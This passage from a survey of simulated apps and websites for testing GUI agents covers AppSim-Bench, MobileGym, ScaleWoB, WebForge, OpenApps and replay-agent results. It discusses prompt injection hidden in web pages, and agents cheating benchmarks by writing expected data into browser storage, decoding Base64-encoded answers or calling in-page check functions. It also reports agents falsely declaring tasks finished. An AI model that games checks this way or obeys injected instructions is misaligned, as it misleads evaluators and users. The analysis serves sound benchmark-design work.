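Replicas used to be expensive because people had to write them. Feng and colleagues had coding agents do much of that work for AppSim-Bench. Its 17 apps include copies of WeChat, Bilibili, the Chinese shopping app JD, Amazon, WhatsApp, Spotify and Uber Eats. They run on Android 13, whereas REAL's replicas are websites.

The designers began by asking 15 volunteers what they do on their phones. They turned the answers into standard task instructions, then worked out what data and pages each app would need. For a WeChat user, they kept the name, picture and status but dropped the time of the last login and the type of phone, because no task depends on them. They then drew up each app's structure. WeChat, for example, has four main tabs, each with the pages the tasks require.

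A coding agent received these plans along with screenshots of the real app and produced a first version. The developer responsible for each app corrected it, and several other people then tested it. The testers completed tasks correctly and also failed them on purpose, to see whether the checking program graded both correctly. They found no grading errors.

Feng and colleagues kept a full log of building their copy of Uber Eats, which covers more kinds of activity than any of their other English-language apps. Its 10 pages took 2 hours and 22 minutes to build and required 23 rounds of human review and correction. The home page, the product page and both cart pages needed three rounds each, while the page for requesting a ride needed one.

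Some of the corrections were cosmetic, such as realigning icons and adding real photographs. Others would have affected what an agent could do. Reviewers had to make the shops on the map clickable, get the search box to respond to typing, correct the quantities in the cart, and fix the route back after a user added an item. Without these fixes, the benchmark might have counted failures caused by the app against the agent.

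At the same pace, all 17 apps would take about 40 hours. This estimate is rough because it's based on one app and probably leaves out planning, writing tasks and testing checks. But 40 hours is still very little time for software that used to take a team of developers weeks.

### How 19 agents did on AppSim-Bench

AppSim-Bench has 557 tasks, each of which requires the agent to change something in the app, give an answer, or both. When the agent answers in ordinary sentences, a separate program extracts the relevant values and a fixed rule compares them with the correct ones. Feng and colleagues checked 3,933 of these extractions by hand and found no errors.

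| Agent | All tasks | Chinese apps | English apps | Up to 5 steps | 11 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.27% | 60.07% | 40.15% | 58.87% | 28.15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.91% | 60.07% | 39.42% | 56.38% | 33.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.73% | 58.66% | 40.51% | 59.22% | 27.41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.55% | 59.36% | 39.42% | 56.74% | 31.11% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 39.14% | 50.88% | 27.01% | 45.74% | 20.74% |
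| MobileAgent-v3.5 | 31.42% | 35.34% | 27.37% | 41.49% | 15.56% |
| V-Droid | 9.87% | 13.43% | 6.20% | 15.25% | 0.74% |

The top four agents are nearly tied, and only four tasks separate Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. MobileAgent-v3.5, the best of the four agents trained specifically to operate screens, scored far below them.

All four leaders scored about 20 percentage points higher on the Chinese apps than on the English ones. Task length explains little of this gap. The English apps have more long tasks, but if Claude Opus 4.7 had succeeded at its average rate for each task length, it would have scored about 51% on the Chinese apps and 49% on the English ones. Tasks that involve numbers don't explain the gap either, since the Chinese apps have more of them. Most of the difference must come from the particular apps and what the tasks ask for. A benchmark with a different selection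 of 17 products could easily have produced a best score of 40% or 60%.

Newer models weren't always better. Doubao-Seed-1.6 beat version 2.0 by about ten points, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5.4 by about four. Both newer models took fewer actions per task than the older ones (10.76 against 15.59 for Doubao, and 10.88 against 23.15 for GPT). They may have stopped too early, although the results don't prove it.

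Every agent failed the same 159 tasks, or 28.55% of the total. In one of them, the agent has to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon shopping cart. The correct total is $3,118.98, but the agents gave lower totals, such as $1,698.98 and $2,868.98, apparently because they stopped scrolling before the end of the cart. Even an app with limited data can therefore make good agents fail, if its designer puts enough data in the right place.

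### Connecting the copies

Many errands involve several products. Someone who forgets a shop password has to request a new one on the shop's site, open the email, follow the link and return to the shop. Garg and colleagues leave tasks that span several applications to future work, as do Feng and colleagues.

*From the Wild Web to the Zoo* introduces Zoo, a simulated web environment that puts several applications on one closed network, including email, online shopping, collaboration tools, web analytics and a service that manages users' identities. A tester can read every application's stored data and reset the whole network to exactly the same starting state. Zoo's designers are mainly interested in security, and connections between sites are a large part of the security problem. For example, an email might persuade an agent to follow a link and enter a password on the wrong site. A tester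 with only a copy of the email program would see the agent click the link but not what it did next.

Google took the idea much further in November 2026 with Mirror Dimension. Europa Press' *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) describes it as a sealed-off internet where Google tests and trains its agents' web browsing. According to Монахова, in *Google создала изолированную «копию интернета» для тестирования ИИ-агентов*, it contains thousands of believable sites and services, including social networks, online shops and banking apps. REAL, by comparison, has 11 sites. However, a banking app can be believable without copying a real one, so Mirror Dimension may be closer to a varied collection of invented sites than to a set of replicas.

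Fraga (2026), in *Google revela a "Dimensão Espelho"*, reports that Google uses this "Mirror Dimension" to simulate attacks on the AI agents in its Chrome browser. One such attack hides instructions in a web page to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Testers can't plant these instructions on a real bank's website, and they wouldn't want an agent with access to a real account to find them. Security testing is therefore one of the strongest reasons to build copies, even imperfect ones.

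### The cost of storing and running copies

A complete open-source program needs a server and a database, and running a hundred attempts at once requires a hundred separate copies of the data. Testers may also have to install everything first. These are serious objections to using open-source programs as stand-ins, particularly for training.

This objection is weaker against replicas. Garg and colleagues host their replicas on the public web, so a tester only needs a browser. Each browser stores the agent's changes separately, and visiting one address on the site clears them.

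This solution has its own drawbacks. Browsers typically limit local storage to about five megabytes per site, which is enough for a few bookings but not for years of email with attachments. Users of the hosted version also depend on its owners to keep it online and unchanged.

Keeping the data in the browser also means that some agents could alter it directly. Garg and colleagues let agents control the browser through its developer tools, which can run any code on the page. In principle, an agent with this access could write the expected booking into local storage and pass without using the site. An agent limited to clicking and typing would find this harder. Garg and colleagues verify submissions to their public leaderboard by hand, which may catch such cheating, but teams that run the benchmark privately have to check for it themselves.

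### Copies that go out of date

The replicas in REAL are fixed, while the products they copy keep changing. After Airbnb has been redesigned a few times, its replica may no longer resemble the current site. Garg and colleagues say they don't guarantee that the content or workflows are current.

An outdated replica causes less trouble than an outdated task on a live site, because a task on a replica remains possible for as long as the replica runs. The agent still has to search, compare, choose dates and pay, and these steps change more slowly than the position of the buttons. A two-year-old replica is therefore good enough for measuring these general skills, but not for showing that an agent can use today's Airbnb.

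Coding agents have also made copies much easier to rebuild. An app like Uber Eats takes two or three hours, which is little work if done once a year. Each rebuild creates a new test, so designers would have to rerun older agents before comparing their scores with those of newer ones. But unlike the designers of a live benchmark, they can keep the old version and choose when to switch.

### Changing one thing at a time

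A tester may want to know whether an agent understands a page or has only learned where the buttons usually are. The tester could move the buttons, leave everything else unchanged and run the agent again. This is difficult in a copy of a commercial product, because many pages share the same parts and a change in one place can break something elsewhere.

Testers can change several settings in the replicas by Garg and colleagues, including the delay before a page responds and the labels that describe buttons to screen readers. In the Uber replica, they can also make the search for a driver fail, change fares and discounts, or load data for New York. A tester can therefore run the same task with and without a failed driver search and attribute any difference in the results to that failure.

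These settings mostly control data, delays and faults, and none of them changes the page's layout or appearance. The designers could add settings that do, such as one that reorders the menus in a Gmail replica, but each would make the replica less faithful to the original. Replicas are therefore good for testing how an agent handles problems in a familiar application, but poor for measuring how much it relies on that familiarity.

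### Copyright and trademarks

Designers of replicas knowingly copy other companies' work without permission. Copyright can cover a product's text, pictures and code, and trademark law protects its name and logo from uses that could confuse people about who makes a product.

Garg and colleagues changed the product names, say they are not affiliated with the companies, and acknowledge that all trademarks belong to their owners. They describe the replicas as "transformative tools for research" and rely on fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Feng and colleagues kept the real names but say they use them only to describe what each app simulates. They restrict AppSim-Bench to non-commercial research in closed environments and say they don't aim to reproduce proprietary services.

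These statements describe what the designers believe or intend, and a court could disagree. US courts decide fair use case by case, looking at the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The market effect favours replicas, because nobody can rent a room on Staynb, so Airbnb loses no customers to it. The purpose is less clear, because Garg works at a company that develops agents and the paper recommends the replicas for training agents as well as testing them. Exceptions in other countries are often narrower.

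Two US cases give replica builders some support. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an appeals court ruled that copyright did not cover a spreadsheet program's menu commands, because they were a method of operating it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use. But neither case was about copying a website's whole appearance, including its colours, icons and photographs.

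The risk of confusing people also depends on where the replica runs. Anyone can open REAL's sites without logging in, so a page that looks like an airline's and asks for card details could alarm a passing visitor or the airline. An app that runs only on a researcher's Android device is much less likely to confuse anyone.

Designers who use open-source stand-ins have fewer legal worries, since the licences allow them to run and modify the software. They still need to consider who owns the data they load into it, such as product photographs or forum posts. Google has an unusual advantage because it can copy Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps without asking another company. Everyone else has to accept some legal risk or build apps that don't copy any particular product, as DigiWorld did with its payment app.

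## The case for simulating only what the agent can see and do

Builders of replicas leave out the companies' servers because they have no access to them. Wu and colleagues, who built the simulated phone MobileGym, argue that an agent working through a screen doesn't need those servers. Like other replicas, many of MobileGym's apps copy named products, including WeChat, Alipay and Reddit. MobileGym differs from a benchmark such as AppSim-Bench mainly in its builders' argument about servers and in how it stores data.

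### Why the screen might be enough

The argument has four steps:

1. The agent learns about the phone only from screenshots.
2. The agent affects the phone only through a fixed set of actions. MobileGym has 17, including tapping, swiping, typing, pressing Back and declaring the task finished.
3. Anything on the company's servers can therefore influence the agent only by changing what appears on the screen.
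4. A simulator that shows the right screen after every action gives the agent the same test as the real app, however it produces those screens.

Wu and colleagues aim for what they call "interaction fidelity", a term they use broadly to cover how the screens look, how they respond to taps and typing, and any changes in data that a task requires.

The fourth step requires the simulator to have its own data and rules for changing them. After the agent pays Alice 50 dollars, the home page has to show the lower balance, the history has to include the payment, and an attempt to send another 200 dollars has to fail. A set of stored pictures can't do this. The data and rules can still be far simpler than a payment company's.

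Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, reach a similar conclusion about training. They hold that "global backend complexity is unnecessary for agent training", and they set a weaker condition for a good imitation:

π*(imitation) ≈ π*(real app)

Here π* is the best way of acting, and the two only have to agree on the given task. This is a sensible goal for training, but it isn't enough for a benchmark, which has to measure agents that make mistakes. Two apps can have the same best route while one offers many more ways to make mistakes.

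### How MobileGym stores a phone in one file

MobileGym runs in a web browser and has 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps, such as Settings, Contacts and Calendar. Its data come in three parts:

- **World data** are the posts, products, songs and places that the agent can look at but not change. The everyday apps have more than 190,000 of these items.
- **App state** is the small amount of data that the agent can change, such as the user's profile, messages and settings.
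- **Phone state** covers things like the battery, the Wi-Fi connection and the volume.

When the agent likes a post, MobileGym records the like in the app state without changing the post itself. It combines the post and the app state to draw the page. A tester therefore only has to save and compare the parts that can change, not the 190,000 items.

Those parts fit into one JSON file, a structured text format. A tester can read the file to see what the agent did, edit it to give the user 180 dollars, or reset the phone in milliseconds by loading an earlier version. Loading the same file in eight browsers gives eight identical phones.

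Each app's navigation is written as a finite-state machine. This is a description of a system as a list of states, together with rules that say which action leads from one state to another. In an app, the states are roughly the pages, menus and pop-ups. A plain finite-state machine remembers nothing except its current state, so it would need a separate payment page for every possible balance. Wu and colleagues use an extended version that also keeps data:

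M = (S, Σ, Δ, s₀, D, G, U)

S is the set of states, Σ the set of user actions, Δ the rules for moving between states, and s₀ the starting state. D holds the app's data, G is a set of conditions on that data, and U is a set of updates to it. Suppose the agent taps Confirm on a payment page. A condition in G checks whether the balance in D covers the amount. If it does, a rule in Δ leads to the success page and an update in U lowers the balance; otherwise, another rule leads to an error message.

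A program can also analyse the description that the app runs from. It can check that every declared route exists, list the possible routes to a page, and find the shortest one.

Wu and colleagues also copied many small behaviors of a real phone, since their absence would be visible to the agent. Pressing Back closes an open keyboard before it leaves the page. If the agent types half a message in WeChat, switches to Alipay to make a transfer and then returns, the draft is still there. Because the apps share one phone, tasks can involve several of them. In one task, the agent finds the cheapest new AirPods on eBay, checks how much money would remain in Alipay after buying them, and writes the result in Notes. Garg and colleagues left multi-app tasks to future work, as did Feng and colleagues.

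MobileGym includes an app called AnswerSheet that has no counterpart on a real phone. If a task asks a question, the agent must enter its reply there, in separate fields for numbers, dates, choices and text. A checking program can then compare 34 with 34 instead of interpreting "about 34 degrees". But an agent that types "34°C" in a number field fails even if it read the temperature correctly, so these scores partly measure whether the agent follows a format.

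### What the lighter design saves

A MobileGym phone uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in about 3 seconds, while an AndroidWorld emulator uses 4.5 GB and takes 78 seconds. One server ran 256 MobileGym phones at once with about 100 GB of memory and completed all 256 test tasks in around six minutes. The same number of emulators would need more than 1,100 GB.

The difference in memory is more reliable than the difference in starting time. Wu and colleagues measured the emulator's 78-second starting time without the hardware acceleration that usually shortens it, and AndroidWorld doesn't restart the emulator before every task. They also report that MobileGym takes up 50 MB on disk, compared with 20 GB for AndroidWorld, but the 50 MB covers only the code. With pictures and other content, MobileGym takes up about 1.5 GB.

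Training benefits most from simulations that take fewer resources to run. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, on 96 simulated phones at once, with eight attempts at each task from the same starting state. Its success rate on the test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%, and most of the gain carried over to a selection of tasks on a real phone.

MobileGym's simulator took longer to build than its ease of running might suggest. Developers explored each real app, coding agents wrote an imitation, and people then compared the two. A typical everyday app took three to four person-days, and all 28 apps took about 60. Feng and colleagues needed far less time for their ten-page copy of Uber Eats, but MobileGym's apps can be much larger. Its copy of WeChat has 100 separate page addresses. Adding tasks takes less time, and one developer working with coding agents added 30 in about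 eight hours.

### Scores and unintended side effects

MobileGym's benchmark has 256 test tasks and 160 separate training tasks. Each task is a template whose wording, details and starting data can vary.

| Agent | Success rate | Success on the 80 hardest tasks | Wrongly declared the task finished | Left unintended side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 21.9% | 34.0% | 5.5% |
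| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 6.2% | 33.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 3.8% | 34.0% | 14.5% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 1.9% | 22.9% | 7.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 1.2% | 30.4% | 14.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8% | 1.6% | 38.6% | 11.0% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 1.6% | 37.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 10.0% |

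Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty after seeing how eight of these agents did, so the low scores on the hardest group partly result from the sorting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures are more informative. It failed 41.2% of its attempts, and in about four-fifths of those failures it reported that it had finished.

Tasks that carry information from one app to another were also hard. Gemini completed 33.0% of them, compared with 76.8% of tasks that follow an ordered series of steps. A benchmark made of separate app copies can't measure this weakness.

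The tester needs access to all of the phone's data to fill in the last column of the table. Qwen3.6-Plus left side effects about three times as often as Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, although their success rates were only six percentage points apart.

The measure is only as accurate as each task's list of permitted changes. For example, if the designer forgets that opening a chat marks its messages as read, the program will count that harmless change as an error by the agent.

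A tester who has the data can also choose not to count side effects. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, compares each training application's database before and after an attempt but allows extra changes. An agent that stars an email while marking it as read still passes. Wu and colleagues are stricter in training and cut the reward by a fifth if the agent reaches its goal but leaves an unintended change.

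### ScaleWoB: build the app first, then add the tasks

If the simulator needs only screens and simple rules, a coding agent may be able to write most of it. In *ScaleWoB*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) produced more than 100 environments for phones, desktop computers and cars, and released 63 of the phone apps with 120 tasks. Each app is a single web page that has no server and stores its data in the browser.

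In the first of two stages, a coding agent receives the app's name, visual style, main features and basic logic, sometimes with screenshots. It writes a specification, builds the app, reviews the result, and uses the review to improve the specification. After a set number of rounds, the app works but contains little data.

In the second stage, a coding agent adds more content and receives the tasks. It changes the app where a task requires something that is missing, and writes a program to check each task. Liu and colleagues separate the stages to keep the app from supporting only the one route a particular task needs. For the same reason, they add several related tasks to each app at once.

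A validation agent then attempts every task. If it succeeds, the task provisionally passes. If it fails, human experts decide whether the agent or the app was at fault, and send faulty apps back for repair. This process could miss a checking program that wrongly passes a failed attempt, because the experts review only attempts marked as failed. Liu and colleagues catch some of these cases with random inspections, and they checked all 120 released tasks by hand.

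The tasks come from 260 requests by 86 people, and the apps cover 20 of the 33 categories in Google's app store. People completed 92.08% of the tasks, while five agents averaged 27.92%. That average somewhat understates the agents' performance because two of them didn't attempt the tasks that require a structured answer, and their overall scores seem to count those tasks as failures. On the tasks that all five attempted, the average is about 36%. The best agent, Doubao-Seed-1.8, completed 42.50% of all tasks, and newer models probably do better.

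Eleven of the tasks are good evidence for simulating only the screen. They require precise gestures, such as dragging a slider to a certain point, setting a date on a rotating picker, or holding a finger on an item to open a menu. People completed all eleven, while Gemini 3 Pro completed five and the other agents averaged between 0.5 and 1.5. The tasks needed realistic controls to reveal this weakness, but they didn't need a server.

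### GUI-Genesis: one small app for each task

Cao and colleagues build much less. Their system, GUI-Genesis, creates a separate web app for every task, containing only what that task needs.

The system first has an existing agent attempt the task in the real app, a small app that runs inside WeChat, and records the screenshots and actions. It uses the recording even if the agent failed, since a failed attempt still shows what the pages look like and how they connect. A code model then plans the files and writes them one by one. Its instructions require a phone-sized screen, styling like the original's, a local database in place of any outside service, and some wrong options alongside the right one. Each generated app still has its own small server, so Cao and colleagues reject only the full complexity of the company's servers.

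The model also writes the function that scores the attempt. For the task "order a beef burger without onions", Cao and colleagues give this example:

r = α × [the cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) × [the cart contains no onion]

Each bracket is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, and α sets how much the burger counts. With α at 0.5, a burger with onions scores 0.5, but so does an empty cart, because it contains no onions. The formula would therefore reward an agent for doing nothing, which is the kind of fault that D'Oro and colleagues screen out of DigiWorld. A better version would check for onions only if there is a burger.

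In GUI-Genesis, the model checks each environment by rereading its own code, mainly the scoring, and then writing a test script that carries out the ideal sequence of actions in a browser. If either check fails, the system tries again, up to five times in all. Of 1,118 environments, 82.65% passed. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of the other roughly 194 so that the set of tasks would match the one in their training on real apps. Generating the whole collection cost $302.12, or about 27 cents per environment.

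Testing the ideal path can't reveal the fault in the burger formula, because an agent that follows that path earns full marks. The same model also writes the app, the scoring and the test, so if it misunderstands the task, all three may be wrong in the same way.

Wu and colleagues object that each of these environments covers only one path through one task. That limit is reasonable for training, where thousands of easily built environments can make up for it. But in a benchmark, an app that contains little besides the right answer and a few decoys would make the task easier than it is in the full app.

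### WebForge and the three-way trade-off

Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers have had to choose among realism, reproducibility and scale. Live websites keep changing, closed environments such as WebArena are too clean, and both require so much human work that their size is limited. They say their system, WebForge, avoids this trade-off by generating whole websites, including disturbances, without human annotation.

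Four AI agents do the work in turn. Yuan and colleagues follow one task through the process, in which the user wants to book a wedding venue in May 2026:

1. **Planning.** Gemini 3 Pro drafts the task and Claude Opus 4.5 revises it. In the finished version, the agent must find a Saturday that falls in a cheap period on a coloured price calendar and in the peak of the white roses on a separate chart. Only 16 May fits. The revision also added a 10% fee that the site mentions on just one page.
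2. **Generation.** A second agent studies three real wedding websites for their layout and style, then writes an eight-page site with photographs and charts.
3. **Refinement.** A third agent repairs the site and makes it messier. It added ten pages so that links such as "Blog" and "Contact" lead somewhere.
4. **Validation.** A fourth agent follows the written solution in a real browser. If it can't reach the right answer within 50 steps, the task goes back for repair or is dropped.

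When the agent makes the booking, the site displays a confirmation code that depends on what the agent entered. Entering the wrong number of guests or the wrong catering produces different codes that look just as valid as the correct one. The tester only has to compare codes, and can tell from a wrong code which mistake the agent made.

The refinement agent adds the disturbances. A cookie notice appears one second after the page loads. An advertisement for a private tour covers the page after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds and does not reappear once closed. The refinement agent also adds artificial network delays.

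WebForge produced 1,260 tasks, of which 934 passed validation. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.9%, and GPT-5.2 completed 59.5%. Gemini completed 58.0% of roughly the hardest third. There were 107 tasks that none of the 14 model set-ups solved. Most of these are probably just hard, but no person checked whether some are faulty.

WebForge helps more with scale than with the other two goals. Its sites don't change over time, but the advertisement appears after a random delay, so two attempts at the same task can differ slightly. A designer could easily fix this by using the same delay in every run.

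Realism is harder to judge. The disturbances are few and familiar, and Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of removing screenshots or stages of the generation process, but not of removing the disturbances. In MobileBench-OL, pop-ups sharply cut one agent's success rate, which suggests that the disturbances matter. The refinement agent also removes some difficulties. It replaced the browser's built-in warning boxes with messages on the page because many automated agents can't close such a box and would get stuck. Those agents will still get stuck on any site that uses these boxes.

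### When the right screen depends on the company

Fraud checks are a problem for the fourth step of Wu and colleagues' argument. A payment company may stop a transfer because of the amount, the recipient, the device or the user's past behaviour. The agent sees only the result, perhaps a request for a second password, so the third step still holds. But to simulate this correctly, a designer must know when the company would show each screen, and people outside the company usually don't know that.

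Wu and colleagues reply that a tester can write such events, including advertisements, incoming messages and network problems, into the simulator's data, although they leave the study of changing content to later research. This approach can test whether an agent copes with a fraud check or a sudden delay. It can't show how often the agent will meet one, because the tester chooses the frequency.

Live recommendations are harder to simulate. A real video app changes its suggestions as the agent watches, whereas MobileGym's feeds come from fixed data. Wu and colleagues argue that fixed content makes results repeatable and gives training a stable reward. Fixed content is enough for a task such as adding a named song to a playlist, but changing suggestions are a large part of the task when the user asks for something new they might like.

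What other users see also matters. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Pandya and colleagues define an application's state as its database, not its appearance. They require a sent message to appear for its recipient, and a cancelled meeting to disappear from both calendars. An agent that uses one account may never see whether the other account was updated, but it will if the recipient is supposed to reply. Yuan and colleagues accept that their static sites can't reproduce two people editing the same document or prices that change by the second. They suggest adding small temporary servers for such tasks.

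A coding agent can now write those servers cheaply. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduces VeriEnv, which recreates a website from screenshots, with a server and a database. It has produced 149 sites, at an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes each. Leaving out the server therefore saves much less building work than it once did, although it still saves memory when hundreds of copies run at once.

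The extra parts introduce more faults. People who checked a sample of VeriEnv's sites found that the main functions worked 90% of the time, but the checking programs gave the correct result for only 76% of tasks. The most common cause of wrong results was a reset that filled the database with different random data. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the programs that validate the tasks finds and fixes such errors. MobileGym avoids the reset problem by loading a saved file.

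### Rare features

MobileGym's apps cover the main uses of the originals and omit less common features. Its version of eBay has nine page addresses. An agent can reach 135 pages in Settings, but 46 are placeholders where it can't change anything. Wu and colleagues leave wider coverage to future work.

Pandya and colleagues give a better defence of omitting features. They call an environment deep if it fully supports every workflow its tasks require. By that standard, a banking app with no mortgage page can be deep if no task involves a mortgage. A booking site that doesn't let the agent set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has. They report that training in shallow environments lowered a model's accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%, while training in deep environments on the same subjects raised it.

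This definition works well for an agent that follows the expected path. But when an agent leaves that path, it can sometimes tell from a missing feature that it has made a mistake, as in AppSim-Bench. On WebForge's wedding site, for example, four of the five venues lead to a page that reads "Content Unavailable".

### Agents that can also run scripts

The first two steps of the argument fail if the agent can do more than look and tap. Many agents now write code, use a command line and call other programs directly. They can open a file that never appears on the screen, so that file must exist and its contents must agree with everything else on the computer.

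These agents could also cheat by running code in the page, as they could in REAL's replicas. Every ScaleWoB page contains a function that checks whether a task is complete and another that resets the app. Yuan and colleagues describe WebForge's stored answers as encrypted, but they are only encoded in Base64, which has no key, so a capable agent could decode them in one step.

MobileGym prevents this by giving the agent only screenshots and accepting only actions from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues also tested only agents that can work from images alone. These restrictions protect the results but limit them to one way of using a computer.

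*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, WildAWM, that instead builds the whole computer. It invents a person with a job, contacts and unfinished business, then has a coding agent fill in that person's computer one day at a time. Each day adds to the websites, files and connected services left by the day before. The system keeps a day's work only if running the same program twice produces exactly the same computer. By the last day, the computers average about 171,600 database records and 50 local files.

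Wang and colleagues made 341 tasks that each require the screen, the command line and at least one connected service. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of them. In one task, the agent writes a script that compares a stock list, a parts list and a product sheet to rank surge protectors. Two of the surge protectors have the same specifications, so the agent has to look at the pictures on a shopping site to find the one with a white body and a digital display. It then adds that one to the cart and messages a colleague. A simulator that produced only screens couldn't run this task, because the script needs real files to read.

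## The case for many varied applications over one faithful one

There are dozens of calendar apps, and each can look different after a redesign, in another language or in a busy month. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue against testing agents on one fixed copy of an app. However faithful the copy, a high score on it shows only that the agent can use that version of that calendar.

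Suppose that an agent's users have many versions of an app between them. The success rate they get overall is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where s₁ is the agent's success rate on the first version, w₁ is that version's share of all use, and so on. A perfect replica gives an accurate value for one of the s terms, while a set of plain, varied apps gives rough values for many of them. The varied apps are the better guide to S if success differs a lot between versions, and if the versions in the test resemble the ones people use.

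### MiniWoB, an early set of simple test pages

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform for agents that use the web with a keyboard and mouse. It included MiniWoB, a collection of web pages with one short task each. The pages measure 160 by 210 pixels, and most tasks score the agent +1 for success or −1 for failure. *LifeMem* (2026) lists clicking buttons, logging in, copying and pasting text, and booking flights among the tasks in the extended version, MiniWoB++.

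These pages already varied a lot. Each task is a template whose details are set by a random number, and this can produce up to billions of different tasks, according to *SeeClick* (2024). In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) created MiniWoB++ by adding harder tasks, including one form whose layout changes and another whose fields change order.

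They also tested a simple policy that chose its steps without reading the page, such as "click an element near the text 'Bob'". It completed 81% of attempts at a basic checkbox task and 78% at the form with changing field order, probably because a step can refer to a field by its label. On the form with a changing layout, it completed 9%. The full agent, which read the page before each action, completed 100% of attempts at all three. So even on toy pages, changing the layout could reveal that an agent wasn't reading the page.

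Researchers still came to see the pages as too simple. *OpenHands* (2024) describes MiniWoB++ as 125 "minimalist web interfaces" whose tasks need fewer steps than WebArena's, stay on one page, and come with step-by-step directions. *WorkArena* (2024) traces a history from such synthetic pages to realistic websites. Ullrich and colleagues say that MiniWoB falls short in realism, and D'Oro and colleagues give MiniWoB++ the lowest grade on their realism scale. Testing an agent on many variations of a form can show how well it fills in the form, but not whether it could find the form in a real application.

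### OpenApps: six apps in eight versions

Ullrich and colleagues designed OpenApps to give agents working applications while needing little computing power, as MiniWoB does. It has a plain to-do list, calendar, messenger, map, shop and code editor, none of which copies an existing product. Testers can change the apps' colours, fonts, text and data by editing a settings file. One copy of OpenApps needs less than 10 MB of memory, whereas a single WebArena site can need more than 100 GB.

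The main experiment used the default apps and seven variants. Three variants changed the look, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or an ornate script font. Four changed the content, with long descriptions, misleading descriptions, adversarial text (such as a banner stating that the task is complete) or a German translation. The fifteen tasks were deliberately easy, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. A task counted as complete only if the apps' whole stored state matched the target, so any extra change meant failure. Seven agents made more than 10,000 attempts in total.

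Ullrich and colleagues measured how much each agent's success on the same task varied between attempts within one version, and how much it varied across all versions. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across all versions was more than twice the one within a version. Some increase is expected, because the overall figure includes both the variation within each version and the differences between versions. But if the overall standard deviation is twice the one within versions, roughly three-quarters of the variance comes from differences between versions. Some of those differences are also due to chance, since each agent had only a few attempts per task.

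The best-known result from OpenApps is that Kimi-VL's success rate fell from 63% in one version to 4% in another. These figures exclude the tasks that Kimi-VL did not solve in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, its success rate fell from 29% to 2%, which is still a large relative drop but from a much lower starting point.

| Agent | Default version | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
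| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (script font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (script font) |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |

The two strongest agents varied by 6 and 13 percentage points, and part of that may be chance. The large swings came from small models that performed poorly anyway. All of these models are more than a year old, so the table is better evidence that an agent can be sensitive to design than of how sensitive current agents are.

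UI-TARS worked from screenshots alone, while the other agents in the table also got a text description of the page's controls, which an unusual font doesn't affect. On a separate set of short tasks, GPT-4o completed all of them with the text description and 11% without it. Changing the theme or language hardly affected either result.

The dark theme's effect on UI-TARS depended on screen resolution. Ullrich and colleagues repeated the test at three resolutions. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, the agent succeeded in 6% of attempts with the dark theme and 69% with the default. At 1280 by 720, the figures were 61% and 63%. Someone who tested only at 1920 by 1080 would wrongly conclude that UI-TARS can't use dark themes.

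Ordinary design choices seem to cause less trouble. In a small test with three to-do tasks, UI-TARS succeeded every time with three popular colour schemes, three additional languages and two popular fonts. With a third popular font, Roboto, its success rate dropped to 33%.

### How a script that never reads the screen matched the model

Variation also stops an agent from passing a test by repeating what worked before. D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a "replay agent", a script of about 1 MB. They ran a frontier model on a benchmark and saved its actions from one successful attempt at each task. The replay agent then repeated the same taps, clicks and typing in the same order, without looking at the screen.

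| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the recordings | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The recordings came from Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and DigiWorld, and from Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld. The MobileWorld result covers 96 of 201 tasks, because the others either needed outside services that the testers couldn't use or didn't work reliably on the testers' machines.

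The script can beat the model because it keeps the model's successes and discards its failures. D'Oro and colleagues prove this for a benchmark in which every task always starts from the same state and the same actions always have the same effect:

1. Suppose the model succeeds at a task with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p.
2. In k independent attempts, it fails every time with probability (1 − p)^k.
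3. It therefore succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and one success is enough to make a recording.
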